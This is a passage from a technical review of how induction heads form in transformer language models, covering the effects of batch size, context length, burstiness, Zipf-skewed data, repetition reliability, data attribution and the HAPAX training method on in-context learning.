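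Attention can't change until $w$ does, so the model again learns what to output before it learns which token to attend to. Both rates are divided by $T$ because the relevant token initially gets only $1/T$ of the attention. Doubling the length $T$ therefore halves both rates, and the plateau lasts slightly more than twice as long.

The results for text and for recall are compatible because lengthening the context has different effects in the two cases. In the recall task, the loss includes only one prediction per sequence, so extra pairs add distractors but no more predictions to learn from. In language modelling, the loss includes a prediction at every position, so doubling the sequence length doubles the training signals per update. Longer stretches of text also contain more repeated word pairs, as Aoyama and colleagues point out. They list harder retrieval as a third effect but think the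 first two outweigh it in their experiments.

The exponents don't show how much each effect contributes. If only the number of tokens per update mattered, the batch and the context would have the same exponent, but the context has the larger one, 0.62 against 0.37. The extra repetition in longer contexts probably doesn't explain the difference, because varying repetition alone changed how steeply the score rose but had no significant effect on the onset. The difference may instead arise because the researchers varied the context at small batches, where extra tokens per update help most, and varied the batch over a higher range, where the benefit was already shrinking.

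The benefit of more context nearly disappears when contexts are already long. With a batch of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates before onset by 11 percent, whereas the law predicts 35 percent. In further runs with a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, onset appeared to move later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that retrieval difficulty becomes the main influence once the other two effects level off, but they say that neither this cause nor the reversal is established. If they are right, the law would predict onsets that are too early for models with long contexts, as it does for the 8,192-token models of Olsson and colleagues.

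Longer contexts might also delay the matching step more than the previous-token head, because matching has to compare content while a previous-token head can rely on position. In another experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the plateau grew with length as $T^{0.29}$ when the relevant token was always at the same position, and as $T^{0.58}$ when it moved around and carried a marker. Nobody has measured the two delays separately in text.

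### Sizes, optimisers and data still to be tried

Aoyama and colleagues trained nothing larger than 350 million weights themselves, and the 13-billion-weight model of Olsson and colleagues has too few snapshots to show when formation began. The ablations by Zucchet and colleagues provide some evidence that size matters little. On the regression task, quadrupling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by about 9 percent, and quadrupling the number of heads by about 25 percent. But the models were small, the task was artificial and doesn't require an induction head, and the researchers did not adjust the learning rate for size.

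The optimiser matters much more on that task. Adam escaped the plateau up to almost a hundred times faster than plain stochastic gradient descent. Doubling the sequence length also extended the plateau by less with Adam, about 50 percent compared with 110 percent without it. The exponents in the law for text could likewise shift with a different optimiser.

The learning rate complicates the batch-size result. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak rate for every batch size, although larger batches often allow a higher one. They also lowered the rate gradually over the billion tokens of training. With a batch of 512, the onset came at about 430 million tokens. If the schedule ended at zero, the rate would have fallen to roughly 60 percent of its peak by then. With a batch of 16 and the same context length, the onset came at about 50 million tokens, when the rate was still close to its peak.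 Some of the flattening at large batches may therefore come from the schedule. The law also doesn't cover batches that grow during training, as they did for the two largest models of Olsson and colleagues.

The training data also varied little. The 35 models were trained on either a web crawl or the Pile. The researchers compared how repetitive newer datasets are but did not train models on them. The timing law has no term for repetition, so it can't be used to estimate how much repetition matters.

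A direct test on a large modern model would need very early checkpoints. With 2 million tokens per update, the law predicts the onset at around update 400. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 256, 512 and 1,000, and the earliest checkpoint in Xu's study of OLMo is at update 1,000. Saving the weights every 20 or 30 updates for the first 1,000 updates would date the onset to within about 60 million tokens.

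## How do burstiness and skewed frequencies change what is learned?

In most of the artificial tasks so far, the pairings changed with every sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. But in ordinary text, a model that has often read "Harry Potter" can predict "Potter" after "Harry" from its weights alone, which researchers call in-weights learning. This removes some of the error that an induction head would otherwise reduce, so the head may form later, never form, or form and then disappear, depending partly on the data. If training stops early, a head that would have formed later looks the same as one that would never have formed.

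### A task with two solutions

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model must predict. Each character class keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise it.

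In a "bursty" sequence, the query's class also appears three times in the context, so the model can copy the label from there. Another class also appears three times, which stops the model from just choosing the most common label. The remaining sequences contain images drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context of these sequences only 0.5 percent of the time, so the model has to rely on memory. Burstiness in this sense makes a class more likely to recur and its label more likely to recur with it. Aoyama and colleagues later separated these two effects in text.

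Chan and colleagues tested the two kinds of learning separately. The context test uses two classes that the model never saw in training, with four images of each. One class is randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, so guessing between the two labels gives 50 percent accuracy. The memory test uses familiar classes with their usual labels but leaves the query's class out of the context. A model that passes the context test is reading labels from the context, but it may not be using an induction head to do so, because both tests measure only behaviour.

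### Which properties favour the context

Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the context test and worse on the memory test. With the share fixed at 90 percent, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. The model with 1,600 classes had memorised less even after equal exposure to each class, so having fewer examples of each class doesn't fully explain the effect.

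Context use also increased when each class had several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence. Variation within classes increased it too, which surprised the researchers because such variation makes the task harder. They compared classes consisting of a single image, the same image with added noise, and 20 drawings by different people. The variation hindered memorising more than it hindered reading from the context.

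Reddy reproduced most of these effects in the two-layer network described earlier:

| Change to the data | Use of context | Memorising | Reddy's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of the query's class in the context | More | Less | The model learns to use the context faster |
| More classes | More | Less | Memorising takes longer |
| More variation within classes | More | Less | Memorising takes longer |
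| A few common classes and many rare ones | High | High for common classes | Common classes are easy to memorise, and rare ones still require the context |

Unlike Chan and colleagues, Reddy tracked the attention heads, but in runs that included sequences that could be solved only from context. The link between the other data effects and the induction head is less direct. The simplified model described earlier, with only previous-token attention and matching, reproduced all of these effects.

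The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of sequences in which the context doesn't help. Reddy's network always ended up memorising if the training data included any, whereas the models of Chan and colleagues still used the context when 10 percent of the sequences were of this kind. Reddy points out that reading from the context can't bring the loss to zero on such data. Chan and colleagues' models, which were larger, may not have trained long enough to switch to memorising.

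The two kinds of learning can coexist. When Reddy mixed in sequences with new classes and random labels, the network needed both kinds to reach zero loss, and it learned both.

### Why a Zipf exponent of one is special

In the experiments above, Chan and colleagues used every class equally often. Words in a language instead roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the item with rank $x$ is

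$$p(x)\propto\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

A higher exponent $\alpha$ concentrates the data in fewer classes. With 12,800 classes, the shares are:

| Exponent | Ten most common classes | Classes ranked below 1,000 | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 92% | To use the context |
| 1 | 29% | 25% | To use the context and memorise common classes |
| 2 | 94% | 0.06% | Mostly to memorise common classes |

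With an exponent of 1, common classes recur often enough to memorise, while a quarter of the data comes from classes too rare to memorise. Chan and colleagues found that models trained on this distribution did well on the context test and also memorised the ten most common classes. Models did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but the researchers caution that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

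In these experiments, data alone wasn't enough for a network to learn to use context. Recurrent networks, an older architecture without attention, never did better than chance on the context test, despite having the same number of weights and the same training data.

### A race between two learning rates

A model might learn to use the context because it lacks the capacity to memorise more classes, or because memorising them takes too long. Nguyen and Reddy tested both explanations in the one-layer transformer described earlier, which needs no previous-token head and uses an MLP to memorise.

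In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments with 100 pairs in the context, the model learned to use the context only if the training set contained more than about 10,000 different pairs. They attribute this threshold to the speed of learning. The MLP's capacity wasn't the limit, since it could eventually memorise even the largest training set they tested, which had 50,000 pairs.

In their simplified model, the MLP and the attention head add their predictions together and affect each other mainly through the error that remains. Let $c_1(t)$ be the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at one-half and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises the pairs, which also slows down the attention head. The model learns to use the context once

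$$I_K(t)=2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

reaches the time that this would take without any memorising, which is approximately

$$t_{\text{ICL}}\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

Here $K$ is the number of pairs in the training set, $N$ the number in the context and $\beta_0$ the initial strength of matching. $I_K$ behaves like a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing, slows down as it memorises, and eventually stops. The model learns to use the context only if

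$$t_{\text{ICL}}<I_K(\infty)$$

In separate experiments with the MLP, the point where the clock stops grew as $K^{0.7}$.

As an example, take 100 pairs in the context and $\beta_0=0$, so that $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is 251. Suppose that the threshold is exactly 10,000 pairs and that the MLP's error shrinks exponentially. The equations then give:

| Pairs in the training set | Clock stops at | Time at which the model learns to use the context |
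|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 95 | Never |
| 12,000 | 285 | 604 |
| 20,000 | 407 | 389 |
| 40,000 | 661 | 315 |
| Unlimited | Never stops | 251 |

The matching-and-copying mechanism never forms below the threshold and forms late just above it. However, Nguyen and Reddy saw it form late in few of about 250 runs near the threshold. Most runs either learned to use the context fairly early or never did, perhaps because the real MLP's error falls more abruptly than in this example.

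Which of the two happens depends on the random starting weights. Raising $\beta_0$ by 0.1 lowers the threshold by 13 percent. A longer context raises the threshold because the correct pair is harder to find. The threshold should grow as the number of pairs in the context to the power 1.43, so doubling the pairs should multiply it by about 2.7. The exponent measured in the full one-layer transformer was 1.41. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* suggests that burstiness might work by shortening the effective context, since it brings items of the same class closer together. If so, burstiness should also lower the threshold.

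Musat and colleagues prove a related result for a two-layer model that does need a previous-token head. Suppose the model has fully memorised the usual successor of every common token. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the other queries whose answer differs from the usual one. The training signal for the induction circuit is then multiplied by

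$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

If both shares are 10 percent, only 19 percent of the signal remains. If both are zero, almost no signal remains to drive the circuit's formation. Burstiness strengthens the signal by a factor of $b$ when the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context. In the 10 percent case, three copies could therefore raise the signal from 19 to 57 percent if the two effects multiply.

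Musat and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that memorising was nearly complete before any of the three parts of the induction circuit had changed much. In their task, a single direction in the weights stores all the memorised pairs, which probably makes memorising unusually quick.

### Slowing down the previous-token head

If the two strategies race, slowing one should change the outcome. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using two-layer transformers with MLPs trained on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. A model can memorise the chains and work out which one produced a sequence, or it can use an induction head to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. The researchers measured attention in both layers, so their results cover the heads as well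 as the predictions.

| Number of chains | What happens to the induction head |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It doesn't form, and the model memorises the chains |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | It forms and later gives way to memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | It forms and should last |

The induction head lasted longer the closer the number of chains was to 7,000, and the researchers estimated the upper threshold by extrapolating to the number at which the head would last indefinitely. They attribute this threshold to how many chains the model can store and retrieve. This capacity therefore determines whether the head lasts, once the speed of memorising has determined whether it forms.

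Gibson and colleagues tested the race by slowing only the learning of previous-token attention, without changing what the model could compute. This roughly doubled the lower threshold. In another experiment, they gave the second layer's MLP the identity of the chain each sequence came from, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold.

The previous-token head therefore matters for a different reason than in the textbook account. The model could still build the complete induction circuit, but with about 94 to 190 chains, learning one part more slowly was enough to keep the circuit from forming.

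### When memorising isn't enough

When memorising alone can't fully solve a task, burstiness changes how the model learns more than what it ends up learning. *Beyond Induction Heads* uses three sets of labels for the same items. All four pairs in a context use the same set, so the model has to work out which set applies before it labels the query. A model that has memorised all three sets but ignores the context is right about a third of the time.

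In the standard setting, where the researchers don't deliberately put the query's item in the context, the model learns in three phases. It first relies on the query alone and reaches 30 to 40 percent accuracy. It then also uses which labels appear in the context and reaches about 75 percent. Finally, the first layer joins each item to its label, as a previous-token head would, and accuracy reaches 100 percent. This circuit has the same first layer as the induction circuit, but its second layer has to use several examples to identify the right set of labels.

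The researchers then put the query's item in the context of a quarter of the sequences. With more copies per context, the model tended to skip the memorising phase. In another test, they put a single copy in a larger share of the sequences, and accuracy rose more smoothly, making the phases less distinct.

These burstiness results are accuracy curves, so they don't show how the heads changed. In a separate experiment, a model with two heads per layer also improved smoothly, but its attention patterns changed abruptly. Blurred phases in the accuracy curves are therefore weak evidence that the circuits form gradually.

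Other data properties removed different phases. With 128 or more classes, the model skipped the phase in which it uses only the set of labels, because four labels out of so many rarely narrow down the answer. With enough variation within classes, it skipped both earlier phases. The model can therefore learn to join items to their labels without going through either phase.

### In-context learning that fades

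Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on the Omniglot task for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer than the original experiments. Every sequence was bursty, so the model could always find the answer in the context. Accuracy on the context test peaked and then disappeared, even though the training loss kept falling. The peak came after 500,000 steps, when the original experiments had already ended, so a low score in those experiments may mean that the models had not yet learned to use the context, not that they never would.

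The longer runs make it easier to tell the outcomes apart:

| Change | Peak on the context test | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 images per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | None | None |
| Wider model | Higher | Slower |
| Deeper model | No clear trend | About the same |

A moderate skew therefore delayed in-context learning, while a strong skew prevented it. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether induction heads formed or what happened to them.

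In-context learning may decline because softmax attention never picks out the matching images perfectly, so memorised labels eventually give a slightly lower loss. In-context learning and memorisation may also compete for space in the residual stream. Wider models kept their in-context learning for longer, but width didn't consistently help models trained on data they could solve only by using the context. The benefit of width therefore probably comes from less competition between the two strategies.

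A penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained, though too strong a penalty brought it back. Applying the penalty only to the MLPs or the image network also helped, while applying it only to attention did not. This fits the theory of Nguyen and Reddy, in which a penalty on attention causes the fading. After the model has learned to use the context, the strength $w$ of copying follows

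$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $c_3$ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. With a penalty of 0.001, $w$ falls from 5.2 to 1.7 and then to 0.09 as $c_3$ falls from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. As the MLP takes over, copying reduces the loss too little to be worth the penalty.

However, the theory predicts fading only with a penalty on attention, but Singh and colleagues saw fading without one, so the penalty can't be the only cause. Reddy saw no fading in the smaller two-layer network and suggests that larger models may slowly memorise a finite training set.

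*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers another explanation of why models generalise before they memorise. In its theory, a rough version of the memorising solution also approximates the general one, so a model goes through a stage of in-context learning before it memorises.

### A rival that uses the same second layer

*Strategy Coopetition*, a later paper by Singh and colleagues, identifies which part of the induction circuit changes. Their two-layer model ends up copying the query's memorised label from the context, and it stays close to chance if the context doesn't contain that label.

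Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context to see which strategy dominated. An induction head gives the swapped label, while the rival strategy gives the usual one. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the model gradually shifted from induction to the rival strategy.

The researchers then combined layers from different points in training. Replacing the second layer with its final version barely changed the model's behaviour at any checkpoint after the phase change. When they instead used the first layer from a single checkpoint throughout, the model's behaviour stopped changing. The shift therefore comes from the first layer, whose heads stop attending to the previous token. The induction heads would seem to have disappeared if measured by a prefix-matching score, although their own weights had hardly changed.

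Gibson and colleagues found the opposite in their Markov-chain model. When the model switched to memorising, the first layer kept attending to the previous state, while the second layer stopped matching and spread its attention over the whole sequence. The half of the circuit that survives seems to be the one that the competing strategy can also use.

Whether induction appears also depends on when the rival strategy forms. Singh and colleagues first trained a model on data that only the rival strategy could solve, then switched to data that allowed both. Induction appeared for a while and then faded if they switched early, but it never appeared if they switched after the rival had fully formed.

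They also found that in-context learning persisted in the two-layer model, and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one, when the query was identical to the matching image in the context. In the standard task, the two are usually different drawings of the same character, which makes matching harder. Variation within classes can therefore help in-context learning emerge by making memorising harder, but later make it less likely to last. A repeated token in text is an exact match, which may help induction heads persist in language models, but none of these experiments trained a language model on text.

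### More prerequisites for learning the circuit

The finished induction circuit needs the same parts whether or not the model can memorise the answers. But a model learns the circuit only if the context helps it predict and enough error remains while the parts are forming. A model capable of forming an induction head may therefore never form one if it memorises the answers first.

Singh and colleagues add that, in their own task, the induction circuit must be close to the path that training takes towards the rival strategy. Induction can then reuse the rival's second layer, as in the experiment described earlier that supplied this layer in advance. This closeness is a help more than a strict requirement, because induction heads also formed in their 2024 experiments, where there was nothing for a rival strategy to memorise.

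The data can also give the previous-token step its own training signal. In the Markov chains of Gibson and colleagues, the next state is slightly more likely than average to be the one just before the current state, so attending one step back is useful even without matching. In a simplified version of their model, previous-token attention therefore grew at first in proportion to training time. When the researchers removed this short-range pattern, previous-token attention grew in proportion to the square of training time, because it then depended on the matching step. Matching grew in proportion to training time in both cases.

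## How much repetition does text need before induction heads form?

Ordinary text is very repetitive. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60 percent of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. A repeated token gives an induction head something to match, but copying the token that came next last time helps only if the same token comes next again. How often this happens seems to matter more than how often individual tokens recur.

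### Chunks with and without repeated pairs

Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition without editing any sentences. They cut web text into chunks of 64 tokens, the model's context length, and chose chunks so that a fixed share of them contained at least one repeated token pair (A B ... A B). They couldn't do this with contexts of 1,024 tokens, because almost every stretch that long repeats some pair.

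When more chunks had repeated pairs, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply (a correlation of 0.93, p = 0.002) and ended higher. Onset also tended to come earlier, but this correlation wasn't significant (−0.64, p = 0.12). With only seven runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The chunks may also differ in other ways, since lists and menus repeat pairs more often than prose does.

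No induction heads formed when repeated pairs appeared in only 30 percent of chunks, the lowest share tested. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, where more than 95 percent of chunks contain no repeated pair. The score can be misleading at these lengths because a head with only four tokens to attend to gives the right one a quarter of its attention by chance. Aoyama and colleagues therefore required a score of 0.72 for contexts of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16, and no model reached the threshold for its context length.

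Induction heads might still have formed if training had continued past a billion tokens, but that would have been very late. With a batch size of 16 and the same context length of 64, they began to form on unselected web text after about 21 million tokens, almost 50 times sooner.

### Frequency and reliability

Counting chunks is crude, because a chunk with one repeated pair counts the same as a chunk with ten. Aoyama and colleagues therefore define two quantities. Repetition frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed them earlier. If $c(w)$ counts how often token $w$ appears in a sequence of $n$ tokens, and $c(b)$ does the same for each pair $b$ of neighbouring tokens, then

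$$f=\frac1n\sum_w\max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad r=\frac{\sum_b\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

In "Mina Okafor wrote that Mina Okafor met Ruth before Mina left town", with each word as one token, three of the twelve tokens are repeats: the second and third "Mina" and the second "Okafor". The frequency is 3/12, or 0.25. Only the second "Mina" is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 1/3. An induction head that always copied would be right once and wrong twice.

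To vary the two separately, the researchers generated text from the bigram statistics of a web corpus, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and sequences of 64. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats, and the second half followed the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and fitted a curve to the best prefix-matching score in each:

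$$\text{score}\approx\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln f+1.251\ln r+2.322)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The predicted score is one-half along the boundary

$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

If the frequency halves, the reliability has to rise by only 30 percent to stay on this line. Two of the combinations below have the same product of frequency and reliability but fall on opposite sides of it:

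| Frequency | Reliability | Product | Reliability on the boundary | Predicted score | Did induction heads form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.24 | Yes |

The last row is a mild exception to the line. The fitted curve is gradual, with a typical error of about 0.14.

Comparing settings with equal products of frequency and reliability is flawed because higher reliability also raises the actual frequency of repeated tokens. When the published procedure copies B after a repeated A, that B is itself a repeated token. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, about 9 percent of tokens in the second half complete a repeated pair, compared with 5 percent when the two values are swapped.

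The conclusion still holds despite this flaw, because no induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, which also gives about 9 percent.

Part of the reason is probably that a reliable repeat lowers the loss by more. Suppose the model would otherwise give B a probability of $q=0.01$. Learning the true probability $r$ then saves, for each repeated token,

$$r\ln\frac{r}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}$$

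This is 1.61 nats at a reliability of 0.5 but only 0.14 at 0.1. Five times as many repeats can't make up for a saving 11 times smaller. The saving can't explain every result, though. By the same calculation, text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 offers a larger total saving than text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, yet only the second produced induction heads. When nearly every token is a repeat, a model can do fairly well by guessing any token that has appeared in the context, which may leave less for an induction head to add.

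The boundary was in the same place when heads were measured by how much they raised the logit of the correct token. But when both values were 0.9, the heads attended strongly to the correct token yet raised its logit less than heads trained on less repetitive text did.

### Ordinary text can fall below the boundary

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four text collections. These are the averages for sequences of 64 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, next to the reliability that the fitted boundary would require:

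| Collection | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile is above the line, but induction heads also formed in the researchers' own natural-text models, which were trained on CC-100 with a context of 64. The boundary therefore can't be a minimum for real text.

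The averages probably obscure the repeats that help a model learn induction. In the generated text, every token has the same chance of repeating its successor, but in real text "Mina" may reliably precede "Okafor" while "the" precedes something new each time. If a tenth of the repeated tokens had a reliability of 0.6 and the rest had 0.01, the average would be about 0.07, as in CC-100, but a model could still learn induction from the reliable tenth. Repetition also varies between chunks, and in CC-100 the standard deviation of reliability is larger than its mean.

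The tokenizer also changes these numbers. A smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and when a word recurs, its pieces repeat in the same order. Some of the repetition that models learn from therefore comes from how researchers tokenize the text.

### Languages in which words don't depend on each other

Repetition alone may not be enough for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages with 10,000 tokens each. The languages differed in whether the next token depended on the current one, whether token frequencies followed a uniform, Gaussian or Zipf-shaped distribution, and whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors, a little like nouns and verbs. The researchers then imposed different levels of repetition on each language.

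| Frequency and reliability | Languages in which the prefix-matching score rose |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the one with dependence, categories and Zipf-shaped frequencies |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All those in which the next token depends on the current one |

Categories and Zipf-shaped frequencies mattered only near the boundary. Without dependence between neighbouring tokens, the score never rose, even with heavy repetition.

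That result is puzzling. If the current token doesn't help predict the next one across contexts, the model can't do well by memorising bigrams, so copying from the context should be more valuable. Induction heads also form in the match-and-copy task of Gonon and colleagues, where the pairings change with every example, so this kind of dependence can't be a general requirement.

Other measures of the same models gave different results. In some languages without dependence, heavy repetition did produce heads that raised the logit of the right token, and the models became better at predicting it. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain the mismatch but suggest that these heads may use another mechanism. They also point out that imposing repetition makes the tokens in the training text depend on each other, even in these languages. The languages without dependence are also much harder to predict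 (9.5 to 13.3 bits of entropy per token, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 for the others), which complicates the comparison.

### Which training texts strengthen an induction head

Instead of designing text, the researchers behind *Mechanistic Data Attribution* looked for the most influential samples in an existing training set. They retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and estimated how much each sample $z$ strengthened a chosen head:

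$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A positive value means giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head. The gradients cover only the head's own weights, so the method misses samples that help indirectly by improving a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

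For the smallest model, the researchers scored all roughly one million samples in updates 1,000 to 1,999 for influence. The top tenth accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, including XML files with long identical strings, LaTeX, code, database records and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg".

The researchers then retrained the models with changes to the data:

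- Leaving out the gradients from the most influential samples, a tenth of the data or less, delayed or weakened the head. Leaving out random samples had almost no effect.
- Duplicating the influential samples made the head form sooner, again unlike duplicating random ones.
- In both cases, the heads eventually reached similar scores.

Influential samples for one induction head also strengthened the others. Control samples with the same repeated pairs and triples, and similar entropy and subject matter, had a weaker effect, so repetition of short sequences doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent by the end of the period studied.

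The same method worked for previous-token heads. In all four models, the researchers' chosen study period for the previous-token head ended before the one for the induction head, by 800 updates in the smallest model and 100 in the others. This fits the textbook order, although the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the weight of individual tokens instead of whole samples. In a 3-million-parameter language model, they estimated how each head would respond if a particular token in its context counted for more in the loss. One pattern of responses linked the induction circuit to tokens that induction can predict. The circuit formed faster when those tokens had more weight, and later or not at all when they had less.

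### Steady pressure and a sudden change

The influential samples were spread evenly over the period studied. Samples from early, middle and late in that period worked equally well as replacements in the 100 updates when the head formed fastest. The researchers conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation, not because of a few special samples.

The even spread is unsurprising, because Pythia's training data is shuffled, but it rules out a sudden run of unusually repetitive text as the cause of the phase change.

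A constant signal can still produce an abrupt change, as in the earlier toy model, a product of three numbers. If removing the most influential samples halved the training signal, every stage in that model would take twice as long, but the curve would keep its shape and reach the same final value. This matches the retraining results, in which the data affected when the heads formed more than how strong they became.

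Accumulation doesn't mean that the head forms after a fixed number of tokens. The batch and context law rules that out, as does another experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, in which the induction score still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored the gradients from a random 95 percent of samples. Removing samples at random makes each update noisier but leaves the proportion of useful repetition unchanged, whereas removing the most repetitive samples weakens the signal.

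### More practice at copying

If repetition speeds up induction heads, adding more of it might also improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 into the Pile. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and those trained with and without snippets used the same amount of compute.

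The snippets increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with a few worked examples. On simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best with natural text alone. Removing the most active 2 percent of induction heads in each layer also hurt models trained on natural text the most. The snippets seem to have produced additional but redundant heads.

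Sabry and Belz also tried snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, but heads for backward copying hardly developed. The causal mask may be part of the reason, because it limits each token's vector to information from that token and earlier ones. In "A B ... B", the vector at A can't contain the information that B comes next, so a head at the second B can't find A by the usual matching step.

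### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the reward for copying. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the text intact but ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the context. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, and this rule excluded 31.7 percent of those tokens from the loss.

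| | Ordinary training | Same number of tokens ignored at random | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, update 5,000 | 93.7% | 93.5% | 13.3% |
| Loss on held-out text, update 5,000 | 2.67 | 2.70 | 3.76 |
| Heads that exceed a prefix-matching score of 0.8 | 12 of 128 | not reported | 1 of 128 |

The random control shows that copying was lost because of which tokens the researchers ignored, not how many. The one strong head under HAPAX developed gradually, over about 1,800 updates, rather than in a sudden phase change.

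HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. After a repeated token, the loss counts only the cases in which something new follows, so the tokens that followed it before are always wrong. In effect, repetition stays as frequent, but its reliability falls to zero. A head that finds one of those earlier tokens can still be useful if it lowers that token's probability. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six did this under HAPAX, compared with two in the ordinary model, which may partly explain why some prefix matching survived.

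Near-copies may be another reason. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with similar encodings. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs that closely resembled earlier ones, which excluded 52.5 percent of all tokens. By the end of training, it was 89 percent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens, compared with 66 percent less under the original rule. Şahin and colleagues also suggest that previous-token heads form for other purposes, such as assembling words from their fragments, and that later heads use them.

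### What happens to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues set out to show that induction heads are major contributors to in-context learning in general, not just to literal copying. HAPAX tests this with tasks whose answer isn't in the context, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Across 34 such tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6 percent.

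In some tasks, the right answer appears among the examples by chance, so a model can succeed by copying it. When the researchers removed those examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. Both learned the tasks at about the same point in training, so these abilities don't depend on the usual phase change. But the scores are low and the tasks are simple, so the result may not extend to more complex reasoning.

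Other experiments seem to disagree because of how they measure in-context learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that in-context learning rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, and presents this as causal evidence that the two are linked. The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than early on. Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they computed it only for tokens that copying can't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared even in the ordinary model.

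Models also seem to have a second way of copying, which works with meaning instead of exact tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and help with tasks such as translation. When they disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Concept heads still developed under HAPAX, which may help explain why the other abilities survived.

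A model may also form fewer induction heads because something else does the copying. Godey and Artzi added a component at the output that points to an earlier position and predicts the token there. With a weight $\lambda$ that the model sets at each position, the prediction becomes

$$p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

Models with this component relied on fewer induction heads, although the text was just as repetitive. The component takes over the induction head's function, but it still needs information about the previous token from earlier layers.
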